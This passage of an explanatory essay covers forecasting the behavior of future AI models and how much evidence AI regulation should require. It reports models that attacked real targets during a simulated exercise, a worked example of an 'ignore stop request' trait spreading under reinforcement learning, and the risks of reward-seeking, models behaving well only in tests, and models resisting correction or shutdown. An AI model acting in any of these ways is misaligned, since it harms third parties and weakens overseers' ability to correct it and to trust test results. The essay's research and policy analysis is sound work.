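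Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30 percent of the time in the copy, but only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The figure may therefore overstate how often they would act this way on the real internet.

Anthropic also found that biased reasoning, such as explaining away signs that a target is real, had generally decreased across its models, and that more alignment training reduced it further. This trend is more hopeful than the one in o3, but the two are compatible because they involve different tendencies and the o3 versions had no safety training. Together they suggest that the effect of greater capability depends heavily on how a company trains the model.

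A forecast based on the general decline would not have predicted the behavior of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as an apparent outlier. Anthropic's tests before release also missed it, because none combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In July, Anthropic said, based on the logs, that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise, but by September it considered that claim too strong. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

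### Can a theory connect today's training to tomorrow's behavior?

A theory of how training produces traits could help predict how untested models will behave. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces one called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

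*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explores a related idea with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form, if each answer spreads in proportion to its reward:

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how strongly the trait and the reward go together. Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts ignore a request to stop. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, because they more often finish the task, and the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.62 and the covariance is 0.072:

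0.072 ÷ 0.62 = 0.12

After one round, 52 percent of attempts would ignore the request, even though nobody meant to reward that. If the grader penalized ignoring the request heavily enough, the covariance would turn negative and the trait would become rarer.

A small simulation in the same paper, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, behaved this way. The reward didn't depend on the trait, but the trait spread when it tended to appear in well-rewarded actions and declined when it tended to appear in poorly rewarded ones. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

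Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for passing one kind of coding test helps only in that environment, so training reinforces it less often as other environments take up more of the run. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

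Activity records lack this kind of link between what a company does now and what its model may do later. But applying the theory to a future model requires knowing which traits the model starts with and how each relates to reward during training. Much of that information doesn't exist until training begins, and then the developer holds it. The theory also works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure. Its supporters could test it convincingly by publishing predictions before a large training run and comparing them with the finished model.

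### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Because the evidence is so limited, people disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Some want AI policy to follow measured evidence and governments to help produce more of it, as Rishi Bommasani and others argued in *Science* in 2025. That June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more disclosure by developers, testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

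The argument for this approach is that rules based on guesses can easily target the wrong thing, such as a fixed amount of training compute. People with very different expectations about AI can also check measured evidence together.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is irreplaceable but object to requiring a lot of it before regulating. They argue that this requirement leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985 used calls for evidence to delay regulation and protect their industries.

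Uuk and colleagues describe a real bias. Researchers can examine thousands of decisions made by a credit-scoring system that discriminates, but they have no records yet of a model that will resist correction in 2029. If both risks have to meet the same standard of evidence, the first will always get attention sooner, even if the second is worse. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators adjust the evidence they expect to the kind of risk.

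The tobacco comparison is less useful for judging the size of the danger. By 1965, researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had become ill, but nobody has studied an AI model that doesn't exist yet. The history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but it can't show that the company's next model is dangerous. A lower standard of proof also needs a way to screen out bad arguments, because anyone can describe a future disaster for which there is no data yet.

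The two camps agree on more than the dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks, and they think Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do much more of this. The camps mainly disagree about whether governments may impose costly rules before the results come in.

Experts advising governments face the same choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

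Part of the dilemma goes away if the standard of evidence depends on the cost of the measure. A measure is worth its cost if the chance of harm is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of the measure ÷ (size of the harm × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose a harm would cost $1 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and removes 1 percent of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1 percent. A halt to large training runs that costs $200 billion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and money is a poor measure of an irreversible loss. But someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 30 percent would both support the rule and oppose the halt. Governments don't need to settle how likely the harm is before adopting cheap measures that also produce evidence.

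### Does a lack of data mean the risk is low, or high?

A lack of data on future systems is a sign of low risk only if a dangerous system would probably have produced evidence by now. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, and a test catches the fault 80 percent of the time with no false alarms. If a model passes, the chance that it has the fault drops from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the test catches only 10 percent of faults, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent, and if nobody has run a test, the chance stays at 10 percent.

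Patent counts and job postings would look much the same whether or not a future model resisted correction, so finding no warning in them is no reason to expect that it will accept correction. The Mythos 5 incident shows that even a real test can miss a fault if it never creates the situation in which the fault appears.

For the same reason, a lack of data doesn't show that the risk is high either. If the record would be empty whether future models were safe or dangerous, we can't use an empty record to tell which they will be. Treating every untested system as dangerous would also misclassify harmless ones.

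A more careful version of the argument is that a dangerous model might behave well in tests on purpose. Højmark and colleagues' results make this possibility worth taking seriously, but it only makes a good test result less informative and can't turn it into evidence of danger. Someone who becomes more worried whether a model passes or fails a test either wasn't worried enough beforehand or isn't learning from the test.

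Uuk and colleagues' review also doesn't settle whether loss of control is likely. Its grade of "weakly plausible" was low because the tests were weak, not because their results were reassuring, so the grade doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. It doesn't show that loss of control is likely either, partly because the researchers chose some studies for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones.

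Some reasons for concern are theoretical and don't depend on these data. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a system that pursues a goal persistently enough may resist interference even if nobody trained it to. This concern depends on whether future models will pursue goals that way. People can reasonably disagree about that, but they should defend their answers with arguments about how AI training works, not with the absence of data.

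### The best case for activity records

Activity records can still help people prepare for systems whose behavior they can't predict. Chip sales, satellite images and job postings can show which companies are likely to train the most capable models, and so whose models to examine. Governments could then ask those companies for access before release, or even during training. They may need such early access, since the o3 study relied on versions that only OpenAI had.

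Records of activity can also show how much time there is to prepare. If a developer is doubling its computing power every few months, a testing program that takes two years to set up will be ready too late. Counts of safety papers and safety jobs, despite their gaps, can show whether work on testing and oversight is keeping up with work on new capabilities. A company that expands its capabilities work much faster than its testing and oversight will have fewer people available to notice if it builds a dangerous model, though it isn't necessarily building one.

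These records have one advantage over behavioral tests, because a model that recognizes a test may change its answers, but it can't easily change the number of cooling towers at a data center or the jobs its developer advertised last year. Companies can hide some of this activity, but that is a different problem from a model behaving well only during tests.

These records would be much more useful if researchers confirmed theories about how training affects a model's behavior. Suppose they found that more varied reinforcement learning makes models more likely to seek reward. Job postings for people who build training environments, or contracts with firms that sell them, would then be early signs of this risk. An analyst could warn regulators, before anyone outside a company had used its next model, that the model needed closer testing for reward-seeking.
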